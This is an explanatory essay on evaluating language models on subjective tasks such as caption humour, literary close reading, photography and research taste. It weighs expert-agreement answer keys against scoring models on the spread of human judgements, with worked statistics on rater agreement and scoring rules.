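# Evaluating language models on aesthetic judgement, humour and other tasks with no single correct answer

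## Tasks with better and worse answers but no correct one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for a language model, with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks use tasks whose results a person can check, such as solving an equation or writing a program that passes its tests. Researchers have also built benchmarks for other questions people ask language models, such as which of two captions is funnier, which photograph is stronger or what a line contributes to a poem. Some answers to these questions are plainly better than others, but no single answer is correct. In *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) survey eight families of related tasks, including humour, metaphor and aesthetic judgement. They note that such tasks often lack a single "ground truth", the correct answer a benchmark would normally use to check a response.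 The subject here is how to score a model without one, and whether to try.

### One caption, three readings

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. One cartoon, by Drew Dernavich, shows enormous mugs. The winning caption, by Bennett Ellenbogen, was "Can you please pass the cow?"

Three readers might explain the joke differently. The first thinks the mugs are so big that it would take a whole cow to supply the milk. This is the apt reading, and *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) gives it too: a reader has to notice that the mugs are oddly large, then connect a large mug with a large amount of milk. The second finds it funny that the speaker asks for a cow in the tone people use to ask for the sugar bowl. This reading is defensible because of the word "please", and it is compatible with the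 first, but it explains less, because the politeness would be about as funny with a horse. The third thinks the speaker is hungry and wants beef. This reading is unreasonable because, as anyone can point out, it doesn't account for the size of the mugs.

Models make mistakes like the beef reading. In another cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and one remarks, "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took the hole to be the modern architecture, but the joke only works if it is the cave. Hessel and colleagues had given GPT-4 a written description of the drawing, so the mistake probably didn't come from misperceiving the image.

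A question about a work can ask for a fact, an interpretation or an evaluation. Whether the mugs are large is a question of fact, as is which instrument plays the melody in a recording, and looking or listening is enough to answer such questions. How the joke works is a question of interpretation. Whether the caption is good, or better than the losing entry "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", is a question of evaluation. The answers partly depend on one another, since nobody gets the joke without noticing the mugs, but a person can understand a joke and not find it funny.

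From here on, an *interpretive task* means a task whose answers people can defend or criticise with reasons, but which can have more than one reasonable answer. Questions of interpretation fit this definition easily. Questions of evaluation fit it when people can give reasons for their judgement that others could weigh, which excludes a bare preference for tea over coffee.

*From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) discusses Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which the elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem" of the Bible. One reading connects the heavenly image with her declining health and approaching death. Another emphasises the gentle comedy of her inspecting heaven with the same practical eye as she does the city. The readings are compatible,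 and both must account for the same details of the text. The paper uses this example to distinguish agreeing with a reading from judging it well supported, a distinction that matters for scoring. Two scholars may prefer different readings but respect each other's, and both may reject a third because the text contradicts it.

### What an answer key does

To score such material, a designer usually writes an *answer key*, the list of responses that count as right. In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options are called *distractors*, and a test that makes the respondent pick exactly one option is a *forced choice*. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, observe that most evaluations of language models assume a single correct response to each item. Researchers call this response the "gold label" and often obtain it by combining people's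 ratings of each item into one.

Right-or-wrong scoring is attractive for three reasons. It costs almost nothing, because a program only has to match letters. The same answers earn the same score whoever runs the test. And it produces a single number, so a developer can compare a new model with last year's model or with a group of people. Grading an essay about a poem has none of these advantages, because a specialist has to read it, and the next specialist may grade it differently.

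What the key *means* can vary a good deal, though, even within one benchmark. Hessel and colleagues built a matching task in which the model sees five captions and must find the one that belongs to the cartoon. For the giant mugs the distractors include "I'd kill for some cream cheese" and "They only allow one carry-on", both of them finalists in other weeks. This key is about as firm as a historical record, since only one of the five captions was an entry for that cartoon. In their ranking task the model instead chooses between two captions for the same cartoon, "pass the cow" and "Insomniacs Anonymous", and the key records which of them the magazine's editors or a crowd of readers rated more highly. To the scoring program the two tasks look alike. But "right" in the ranking task means "what this audience preferred", so a question of evaluation has become a question of fact about an audience.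 That is a legitimate thing to measure, as long as nobody takes it for a proof of funniness, and Hessel and colleagues warn against doing so: "disagreement about what is funny is expected and valid". (For a further task, explaining the joke, they used no key at all and asked people to choose between a human explanation and a model's.)

*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) still uses this format. One of its prompts asks a model which of two captions is funnier and supplies in advance the answer that its reasoning must support. A key with one entry also marks a reasonable answer wrong whenever the *response set*, meaning all the options a respondent considers reasonable for an item, has more than one member. This problem grows as questions become more open.

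### Why people give different answers

Many answer keys come from human raters, so it matters why raters disagree. The simplest reason is that a rater made a mistake, such as losing focus, misreading the instructions or overlooking a detail.

The wording of a question may also be ambiguous. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of asking whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Neither rater is wrong, because the question doesn't include enough information to determine which meaning is intended.

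A vague criterion causes a different problem. Raters understand the question but haven't been told what threshold to use. If they are asked "Is this caption funny?", for example, they don't know whether a faint smile is enough for a yes.

Finally, raters may understand the item and the question in the same way and still disagree because their tastes or readings differ. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls such an item "polyphonic" and distinguishes it from an ambiguous one. Its example is the statement "I hate boomers", whose meaning is clear, though people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. This is arguably another case of a vague criterion, since a stricter definition of hate speech might settle it, and the border between vagueness and real difference is probably not sharp. A practical test is to tighten the instructions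 and see whether the disagreement goes away.

That test is unreliable because a designer can nearly always get raters to agree by changing the question. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline under which a comment counts as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every item then has a determinate answer, but the results are misleading if the list is poor. Likewise, raters told to call a caption funny if it contains a pun would agree almost perfectly, but only on whether it contains a pun.

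Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They identify five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. Their main point is that problems that look the same in the finished data need different fixes. Training raters better may fix errors, and rewriting a question may fix ambiguity. Neither will remove differences of taste, and it is not obvious that a designer should want to remove them.

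For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments online, raters reviewed the cases where they had differed and explained why. At first they had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. Agreement rose to at least 72% for every question after they corrected errors and counted cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct. They classed most of the remaining disagreements as subjective, meaning that they disagreed but recognised that the other answer rested on a valid understanding of the comment. An earlier study of offensive language by Sandri and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), also found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement. Both studies concern offensive language rather than art, so the proportions may not carry over to captions or paintings. They do suggest that a plain count of mismatches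 combines errors, equally acceptable answers and subjective disagreements.

### Raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to compute but can mislead, because raters can agree by accident. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a task of finding a kind of passage that makes up about 1% of a text. Two raters who marked entirely different passages would still agree on 98% of the text.

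A chance-corrected measure allows for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance alone had assigned the labels. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. Alpha works for any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. On a numerical scale it can also weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

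Artstein gives an invented example in which raw agreement is high but alpha is near zero. Two raters read 100 questions such as "Would you like some tea?" and decide whether each is a request for information or an offer.

| | Rater B: request | Rater B: offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: request** | 78 | 8 |
| **Rater A: offer** | 12 | 2 |

The raters agree on 78 + 2 = 80 questions, so raw agreement is 80% and Dₒ is 0.20. They used 200 labels in total, 176 "request" and 24 "offer". The chance that two labels drawn at random from these 200 differ is 2 × 176 × 24 / (200 × 199), or about 0.2123. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.2123, or 0.058. The raters did hardly better than chance because they agreed on only two of the 22 questions in which at least one of them saw an offer.

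Alpha can also be misleadingly high. Artstein adds 100 statements, such as "You need milk in your tea", which the raters sort into offers and assertions with an alpha of 0.187. Pooling the two sets raises alpha to 0.698, although raw agreement is 82% on the combined set, compared with 80% on the questions alone. Alpha rises because the raters can tell questions from statements, not because they have become better at spotting offers. Similarly, a humour benchmark that mixes hopeless captions with good ones could report a respectable alpha even if its raters did not agree on which of the good ones is best.

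Researchers in computational linguistics conventionally treat an alpha above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes accept a little less. That threshold is a doubtful guide for interpretive tasks. As *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out, measures like alpha do not identify the cause of low agreement, which may be careless raters, loose guidelines or a subject on which people differ. Nor does a high alpha show that the raters are right, because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, they can agree while all misunderstanding the concept in the same way. For example, readers may agree about a text because they all missed the same allusion.

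### Hume and Kant on taste

Hume discussed the philosophical problem behind these statistics in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where he argues that some judgements of taste are better than others. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as a mountain. Hume thinks the claim that all tastes are equal is plausible only when the works being compared are nearly equal. He grants that the opposing view, that no standard of taste exists, also sounds like common sense. On that view, only one of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object are all right, because a feeling does not claim to represent anything in the object.

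Hume thinks some judgements of taste are better than others because some people perceive more. In a story he borrows from *Don Quixote*, two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Good critics are like these tasters. They have good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice and wide experience of comparing works, and they are free of prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics. He admits that they are rare and hard to identify, but says that who they are is a question of fact. Even good critics will differ blamelessly because of their temperament, age or the customs of their country. No standard can settle these differences, such as a reader's preference for Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty.

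Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), accepts that a judgement of taste asks for everyone's agreement. Someone who calls a flower beautiful demands that others find it so, whereas someone who merely likes its smell does not. But no proof can compel others to agree. If a poem leaves a reader cold, a hundred admirers may make him doubt his taste, but neither they nor the critics' rules can show that he is wrong. Kant says that the validity of such a judgement does not rest on "a collection of votes", yet most gold labels are in effect collections of annotators' votes.

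The two philosophers disagree about what a panel of experts could establish. Hume holds that the panel's joint verdict *is* the standard, at least where the works differ greatly in quality, while Kant treats the verdict as a fact about the panel. Their disagreement mainly concerns evaluation. The beef reading of the cartoon is still bad on either view, because its problem is that it doesn't fit the evidence, which isn't a matter of taste.

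### Four positions

People who design or criticise benchmarks take roughly four positions. Some would write an answer key but restrict it to items on which qualified experts agree. Others would keep the disagreement and score a model by how closely its answers match the distribution of human judgements. Hershcovich and colleagues develop a third approach for literature, which grades the reasons a model gives and allows more than one verdict. Some critics, on grounds close to Kant's, would not score taste at all.

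## The case for an answer key based on expert agreement

Emptying the cask proved Hume's wine tasters right. No such test exists for judgements of a poem or a photograph, so defenders of answer keys rely on agreement between competent judges. Suppose ten editors read the same two captions without consulting one another, and nine prefer the same one. If each editor had chosen at random, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in fifty. The simplest explanation is that the editors noticed something about the captions, in which case a model's judgement of them can be right or wrong.

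The answer key includes only items on which experts largely agree, so this position doesn't require them to agree about everything. A model that keeps choosing captions that nine out of ten editors rejected is missing something that trained readers can see. That is useful to know even for someone who thinks there is no fact about which of two excellent captions is funnier.

An answer key based on expert agreement also keeps the practical advantages of right-or-wrong scoring, because the designer needs the judges only once. Sending every new model's answers to a panel means paying for the same work each time, and the members of the panel change.

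The editors may instead agree because they went to the same schools and learned the same conventions. A defender of the answer key can reply that knowing the conventions is part of being a good editor, and that a model meant to help with captions should know them too. That seems right, but it weakens the claim, because the score then measures whether a model knows what these editors value, which is a narrower ability than recognising a good caption.

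### Tests of taste before language models

Psychologists faced the same problem a century ago and wrote a key without ranking any real works. In *A Measure of Ability to Judge Poetry* (1921), Allan Abbott and M. R. Trabue took short passages by established poets and wrote three worse versions of each. One was more sentimental, one had more prosaic imagery, and one had a clumsy metre. Readers had to pick the best of the four.

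To take an example that isn't from the test, a designer could spoil the metre of Blake's "Tyger Tyger, burning bright, / In the forests of the night" by changing it to "Tiger, tiger, shining very brightly, in the forests at night". The designer would know which version is worse because they had damaged it deliberately. Few readers of English verse would prefer the spoiled version, and a teacher could show anyone who did where the rhythm breaks down.

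The method assumes that every change made the poem worse, but even a good poet can write a weak line that a change might improve. Readers may also recognise the original instead of judging it. That would be a serious problem if anyone gave the test to a language model, because its training text almost certainly contains many copies of Blake's poem.

The German painter Karl Otto Götz drew new abstract designs so that respondents would not recognise them. In the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, which he published in 1979 with the psychologist Hans Eysenck and others, each item pairs one of his designs with a copy that has a deliberate fault of composition. All eight expert judges agreed on the better design in each pair. The instructions tell respondents to choose the more harmonious design, whether or not they like it more. This wording matters because people can more easily be wrong about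 which design is more harmonious than about which one they like.

Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme found statistical weaknesses in the test and cut it from 50 pairs to 25 in 2017. Guido Corradi and colleagues argued in *A New Conception of Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity* (2020) that no such repair would be enough, because the idea of scoring people against an external standard of beauty was itself flawed. They proposed instead measuring how strongly a feature such as symmetry or complexity affects what a given person likes. By this definition, two people can differ in sensitivity without either being wrong.

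In December 2025, Yao and Zhuang gave the same test to multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or audio as input, in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have “Good Taste”?* The criticism by Corradi and colleagues applies equally to models and people. A high score would show that a model agrees with Götz and eight judges about harmony, which counts as good taste only if one accepts those judges as the standard.

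### How to build a key from experts' verdicts

Damaging a work on purpose doesn't help when the question is which of two real works is better, so the designer has to build the key from people's verdicts. One of the most detailed accounts of how to do this comes from outside the arts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Like a judgement about a poem, such a preference is open to argument and has no correct answer. An earlier benchmark, *TastyBench* (2025), avoided expert panels by asking models to predict how quickly a paper gathers citations, but its designers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of quality.

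The first step is to choose the judges. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. The answer key therefore reflects only this group's preferences, and a panel of senior professors might have preferred different proposals.

The judges then work alone, because a persuasive colleague could otherwise create agreement that didn't exist before. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had written 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. At this stage the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

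Next they discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores, because some disagreements are mistakes. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9%, somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct both. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. In one conversation, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step that the field needed, while the partner found it unoriginal. They understood each other but kept their rankings.

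To find out whether discussion had improved the verdicts, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people who had read the same proposals but talked to each other instead. Comparing discussion partners would have proved little, since people who have just talked something over may agree out of politeness. The results for proposals that addressed the same question were:

| Verdicts compared with the other pair of researchers | Agreement |
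|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion raised agreement only when a researcher came out of it strongly confident. The evidence for this is thin, because the 68% and 83% figures come from 58 and 18 comparisons respectively. Still, averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something that averaging did not.

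The fourth step is to filter the pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. After filtering, they had 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances and ended with 92 pairs.

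The last step is to publish the key, or at least let others use it. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues put the key to their literary benchmark, discussed below, online for anyone to download. Baig and colleagues share theirs with AI safety researchers on request. Open access makes scores easier to reproduce, but it also makes the answers more likely to end up in a later model's training data.

Based on the schedule in the paper, the 92 pairs took about 90 hours of researchers' time. Testing another model takes no more of their time.

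### How much chance survives a filter

In a summary of their work, Baig and colleagues explain that they looked for cases where people agree, because disagreement leaves the right answer unclear. Other designers apply the same idea more directly by keeping only the items on which all their raters gave the same answer. A simple calculation shows that many items can still pass this filter by chance.

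Suppose a designer has 1,000 pairs of captions. Experts are evenly split on 600 of them. On each of the other 400, 95% of experts prefer the same caption. The designer can't tell which pairs are which, so they ask three experts about every pair and keep those on which all three agree.

Three experts will all agree by chance on an evenly split pair with probability 2 × 0.5³, or 0.25, so 150 of the 600 such pairs enter the answer key. They will all agree on a lopsided pair with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³, or about 0.857, so 343 of the 400 lopsided pairs enter it. The key therefore has 493 entries, and 150 of them, or 30%, have a "right" answer that was determined by chance.

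A perfect respondent, who always knows which caption most experts prefer, would get practically all of the 343 lopsided pairs right but could only guess on the other 150, and so would score (343 + 75) / 493, or 85%. This is the *ceiling*, the best score any respondent could get given how much the reference raters disagree. A fourth expert from the same population would score a little lower, at 81%. That expert would dispute nearly one answer in five, even though the designer could truthfully report that the raters were unanimous on every item.

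Asking more experts helps:

| Experts who must all agree | Evenly split pairs kept | Lopsided pairs kept | Share of the key due to chance | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 343 | 30% | 85% |
| 5 | 38 | 310 | 11% | 95% |
| 8 | 5 | 265 | 2% | 99% |

Requiring unanimity among eight judges, the number Götz used, would remove nearly all the evenly split pairs, but also a third of the lopsided ones. Accepting agreement among seven of the eight would keep 377 lopsided pairs, but also 42 evenly split ones. The calculation also assumes that experts judge independently. If they have discussed the items first, or learned from the same teacher, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judges.

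A designer can detect leftover chance by showing the finished key to experts who had no part in making it. But the same agreement rate can occur with different ceilings. In the example, the fourth expert agrees with 81% of the key and the ceiling is 85%. If every pair in a key instead split experts 81 to 19, a fresh expert would still agree 81% of the time, but a respondent who always knew the majority view could score about 99%. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs several fresh verdicts on each item, not just an average over all items.

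### What happens when new experts take the test

Each answer in Baig and colleagues' key is the opinion of a single researcher, whom the filter selected for confidence rather than for agreement with others. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers. Baig and colleagues also collected verdicts from two other researchers, who agreed with the key on 63 pairs of proposals, disagreed with it on 16, and were evenly divided or expressed no preference on the remaining 13. These verdicts show that the key is not quite a record of consensus. A model that matched the two researchers' opinions exactly would lose points on the 16 pairs where they disagreed with the key.

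In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) based an answer key for close reading on an instructor's marks. Close reading is the detailed analysis of how a text's language produces its meaning. They collected 49 exam essays from an introductory university course on classical literature and discarded those graded below 80%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the students' claims about each passage, and these became the right answers. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, wrote most of the distractors. The instructor also checked that three less reasonable alternatives could be written for each right answer. The finished benchmark has 1,331 multiple-choice questions.

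The 19 models that Sui and colleagues tested scored between 49.7% (OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model) and 69.7% (Microsoft's Phi-4), compared with about 25% for guessing. Sui and colleagues report that models trailed experienced human readers on 10 of the 11 types of question. That comparison uses the highest score among three human readers for each type, and each reader answered only a small sample of the questions. The three readers, all doctoral students in the humanities, averaged 65.6% overall, below Phi-4. Their average was higher than the best model's score on three types of question and equal to it on a fourth. A fairer summary is that the best models of the time did about as well as the doctoral students. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

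The readers' results are more useful as a check on the key. When a question asked where in the passage a stylistic feature occurred, the readers averaged 97.5% and the best model scored 98.6%. When a question asked which piece of historical or cultural background mattered most to the passage, the three readers scored 0%, 67% and 29%. The best models scored 36% on these questions, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The students who wrote the essays presumably had good reasons for their choices of background, but neither people nor models could reliably work out those choices from the passage. There may be no expert agreement on such questions for a key to record. Over all question types, Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of readers ranged from 0.52 to 0.64, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. It was lowest between a reader from the English department and one from Classics.

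*AesTest* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a photography benchmark, shows the same contrast. It has 8,757 multiple-choice questions about images and takes most of its answers from labels in existing datasets. Ten amateurs and five professional photographers answered a random sample of 100 questions.

A photo-framing task gives strong support for this kind of answer key. Wang and colleagues took a highly rated photograph, used a program to generate more of the scene beyond its edges, and asked which of several framings was best. The correct answer was the original framing and the wrong answers were nearby crops, so the task used the old method of pairing a good work with a worse version. Professionals scored 83%, amateurs 35% and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The professionals' result is based on only part of a 100-question sample,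 but a 48-point gap between trained and untrained people is what Hume would have predicted. It is also the best evidence here that experts can see something in a work that others miss.

On the rest of the benchmark, models outscored professionals. On questions that asked which critique fitted a photograph, professionals scored 44%, amateurs 40% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 61%. On questions about style, emotion and overall quality, professionals scored 51% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 58%. Across all tasks, professionals scored 54% and Qwen 53%. But professionals disagreed with the key on more than half of the critique questions, so the key does not represent what professionals agree on, and a model that matches it more often than they do has not shown better taste. The model may have learned the usual pattern of labels in such datasets, or found a clue in the wording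 of the wrong options, which another model had written. The similar overall scores are therefore weak evidence that models had nearly caught up with professional photographers in 2025.

### What a score on a filtered key can support

In the August 2026 results for Anthropic's benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance and the others can't be distinguished from guessing. If all 19 models guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring 60% or higher would be roughly two in five. Fable 5 did improve steadily from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason,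 which is some evidence against luck. Newer models did not obviously do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%.

The results of *TASTE* suggest that models judge research less well than researchers do, but the way the researchers reached their verdicts limits this conclusion. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed their verdicts before the final scoring, while the models worked alone. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

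The human agreement figure is also less reliable than it appears. When the two proposals in a pair came from different questions, few researchers had scored both, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal, often from different people, and compared the two. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the 92 pairs, and agreement with the key on those was 83%. Four proposals also appear ten times each. Removing the pairs that contain them leaves 52 pairs. On these, human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which reduces the gap between the researchers and the best model from 17 points to 8.

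In the main test, each model had to predict one particular researcher's verdict rather than give its own opinion. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Models shown examples of past verdicts often resorted to crude rules about individuals, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like. A model could score well that way without being any better at judging research. The prediction version of the test fits Kant's description of a verdict as a fact about the people who gave it almost literally.

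Above all, filtering changes which items a score covers. Before filtering, the researchers' revised scores yielded 353 preferences between proposals that addressed the same question. Only 65 of these were held with strong confidence, and only 19 of those also had a gap of two points. A model's score on those 19 covers only cases where a confident researcher thought one proposal was much better than the other. It doesn't show how the model would handle the other 95%, which include the close decisions where someone choosing between research projects would most want help.

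An answer key based on expert agreement is still a good way to test whether a model can spot a very bad proposal, because it consists of clear cases. But the score is misleading if a designer reports it as "research taste" or "aesthetic intelligence" without giving the share of items that the filter removed. Experts tend to disagree about strange or new work, so the filter removes more of it. A poetry key, for example, would contain plenty of competent sonnets and spoiled ones, but not much strange or new poetry.

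## The case for scoring against the spread of human judgements

A filter that keeps only clear cases removes the captions that readers disagree about. Other researchers would keep those captions and ask the model to predict how readers split. Suppose 60 of 100 readers find a caption funny and 40 don't. If they all understood the cartoon and the question, nobody has made a mistake, and the model should predict the 60/40 split. A majority vote would label this caption "funny", the same label it would give a caption that 95 of 100 readers found funny.

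An editor would want to know how readers split over a caption, because one that 40% of them don't find funny might suit an inside page but not a cover. Predicting the split also doesn't require anyone to claim that the caption *is* funny. The votes only have to show how readers responded, which anyone can check by asking more readers. They don't have to prove a judgement of taste, which Kant denied a collection of votes could do.

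### From noise to variation

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early statement of this view. Aroyo and Welty had asked many people to interpret the same sentences, and they proposed a theory of "crowd truth", in which a crowd's answers show "the range of reasonable interpretations" of a sentence. They also held that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but a benchmark designer can reject that claim and still think it worth recording how people's judgements differ.

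Disagreements between raters do not seem to come only from carelessness or from having too few raters. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted with more ratings and with different amounts of context. Inference depends less on taste than humour does, so people will probably disagree at least as persistently about what is funny.

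People on either side of a split are not necessarily unsure of their answers. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) had five people judge each of 225 statements against a photograph's caption and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence averaged 5.4 when all five gave the same answer and 4.7 when they split three to two. Both the minority and the majority were fairly confident, which makes the splits hard to explain as mere guessing.

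Majority voting can also produce contradictory labels, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) pointed out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Suppose two almost identical puns are judged by different panels of three. If the first panel happens to include two people who like puns and the second only one, the first pun is labelled "funny" and the second "not funny", although no reader was inconsistent. Davani and colleagues also warned that majority votes leave out minority perspectives.

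*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term that researchers now use, *human label variation*, for plausible differences between people's labels, excluding errors such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. She also noticed that most papers proposing new methods for learning from varied labels still tested those methods against a single label per item. The habit has lasted, and Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) describe a "consensus trap" in which projects treat differences between raters as technical noise, based on their review of research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025.

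### New answers to old benchmark questions

If a benchmark publishes only its answer key, nobody can tell which of its items divide people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, therefore took 30 items from each of nine existing benchmarks and put them to 117 people recruited online. They collected 2,685 responses, or about ten per item. Participants moved a slider between two answers instead of choosing one, and Ying and colleagues counted a response as agreeing with the key if it fell on the key's side of the midpoint. (Where an item had several separate options, they took the option with the highest rating.)

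People agreed with the answer keys 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions, 73% on both irony and dark humour, and only 45% on a test of whether a remark is supportive. The paper gives 50% as the chance level for that last test, but the test has three possible answers and the slider had three roughly equal bands, so random responses would match the key about a third of the time. People did only a little better than that. The key labels one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", as "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

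The 73% for dark humour could mean that every item divides people 73 to 27. It could also mean that everyone agrees with the key on 73% of the items and rejects it on the rest, in which case the benchmark has many bad labels and no human label variation. The paper's examples suggest some of each. Participants' ratings of whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic clustered at both ends of the scale. But the paper also lists a riddle about how jelly differs from jam, with the answer "You can't jelly a clown into the tiny car", as an item whose official label, "joke", doesn't fit most people's intuition.

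Even there, the answer key may still be right, because the question was whether somebody *intended* the text as a joke, and a writer can intend a joke that most readers don't recognise. The fresh answers are better evidence of how readers take these texts than of what the writers meant, and the benchmark's designer has to decide which of the two to measure.

### How to score a predicted split

A *soft label* gives the share of human raters who chose each answer. For the caption above, it is 0.6 for "funny" and 0.4 for "not funny". The model's probabilities for the same answers are compared with these shares. To get them, a tester can ask the model what percentage of people would say "funny", or ask it many times whether the caption is funny and count the answers. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that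 asking for the percentage worked better in 98% of their comparisons on the most divisive items.

The *Brier score* measures how far a probability is from what happened, so lower is better. If the model gives probability *p* to "funny", its score against one reader is (1 − *p*)² when that reader finds the caption funny and *p*² when the reader doesn't. If a share *h* of readers find it funny, the expected score is

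h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p² = h(1 − h) + (p − h)²

The term h(1 − h) in the expected Brier score comes from disagreement among readers, and no model can reduce it. For a 60/40 split it is 0.24. The other term is the model's error. A model that gives "funny" a probability of 100% adds 0.16 and scores 0.40, while a model that reports 60% adds nothing and scores 0.24. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true share.

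Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, uses a version that leaves out the unavoidable part and compares the two lists directly, adding up (pₖ − hₖ)² over every answer *k*. This gives 0.32 for the certain model and 0 for the one that reports 60%. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(h‖p) = Σₖ hₖ log(hₖ / pₖ)

which is also 0 for a perfect match but becomes infinite if the model rules out an answer that somebody gives. Here are both measures for the same caption, with natural logarithms:

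| Model's probability for "funny" | Expected Brier score | KL divergence | Most probable answer matches the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | infinite | yes |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.31 | yes |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0 | yes |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | tie |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.08 | no |

A model that reports 40% picks the wrong majority, yet it describes these readers better than one that picks the right majority but reports 100%. Accuracy against the majority label doesn't measure how well a model describes the readers. If the scoring program takes only the most probable answer, the models that report 100% and 60% get the same score. If the models instead answer at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model that reports 100% scores 100%, while the model that reports 60% has an expected score of only 60%.

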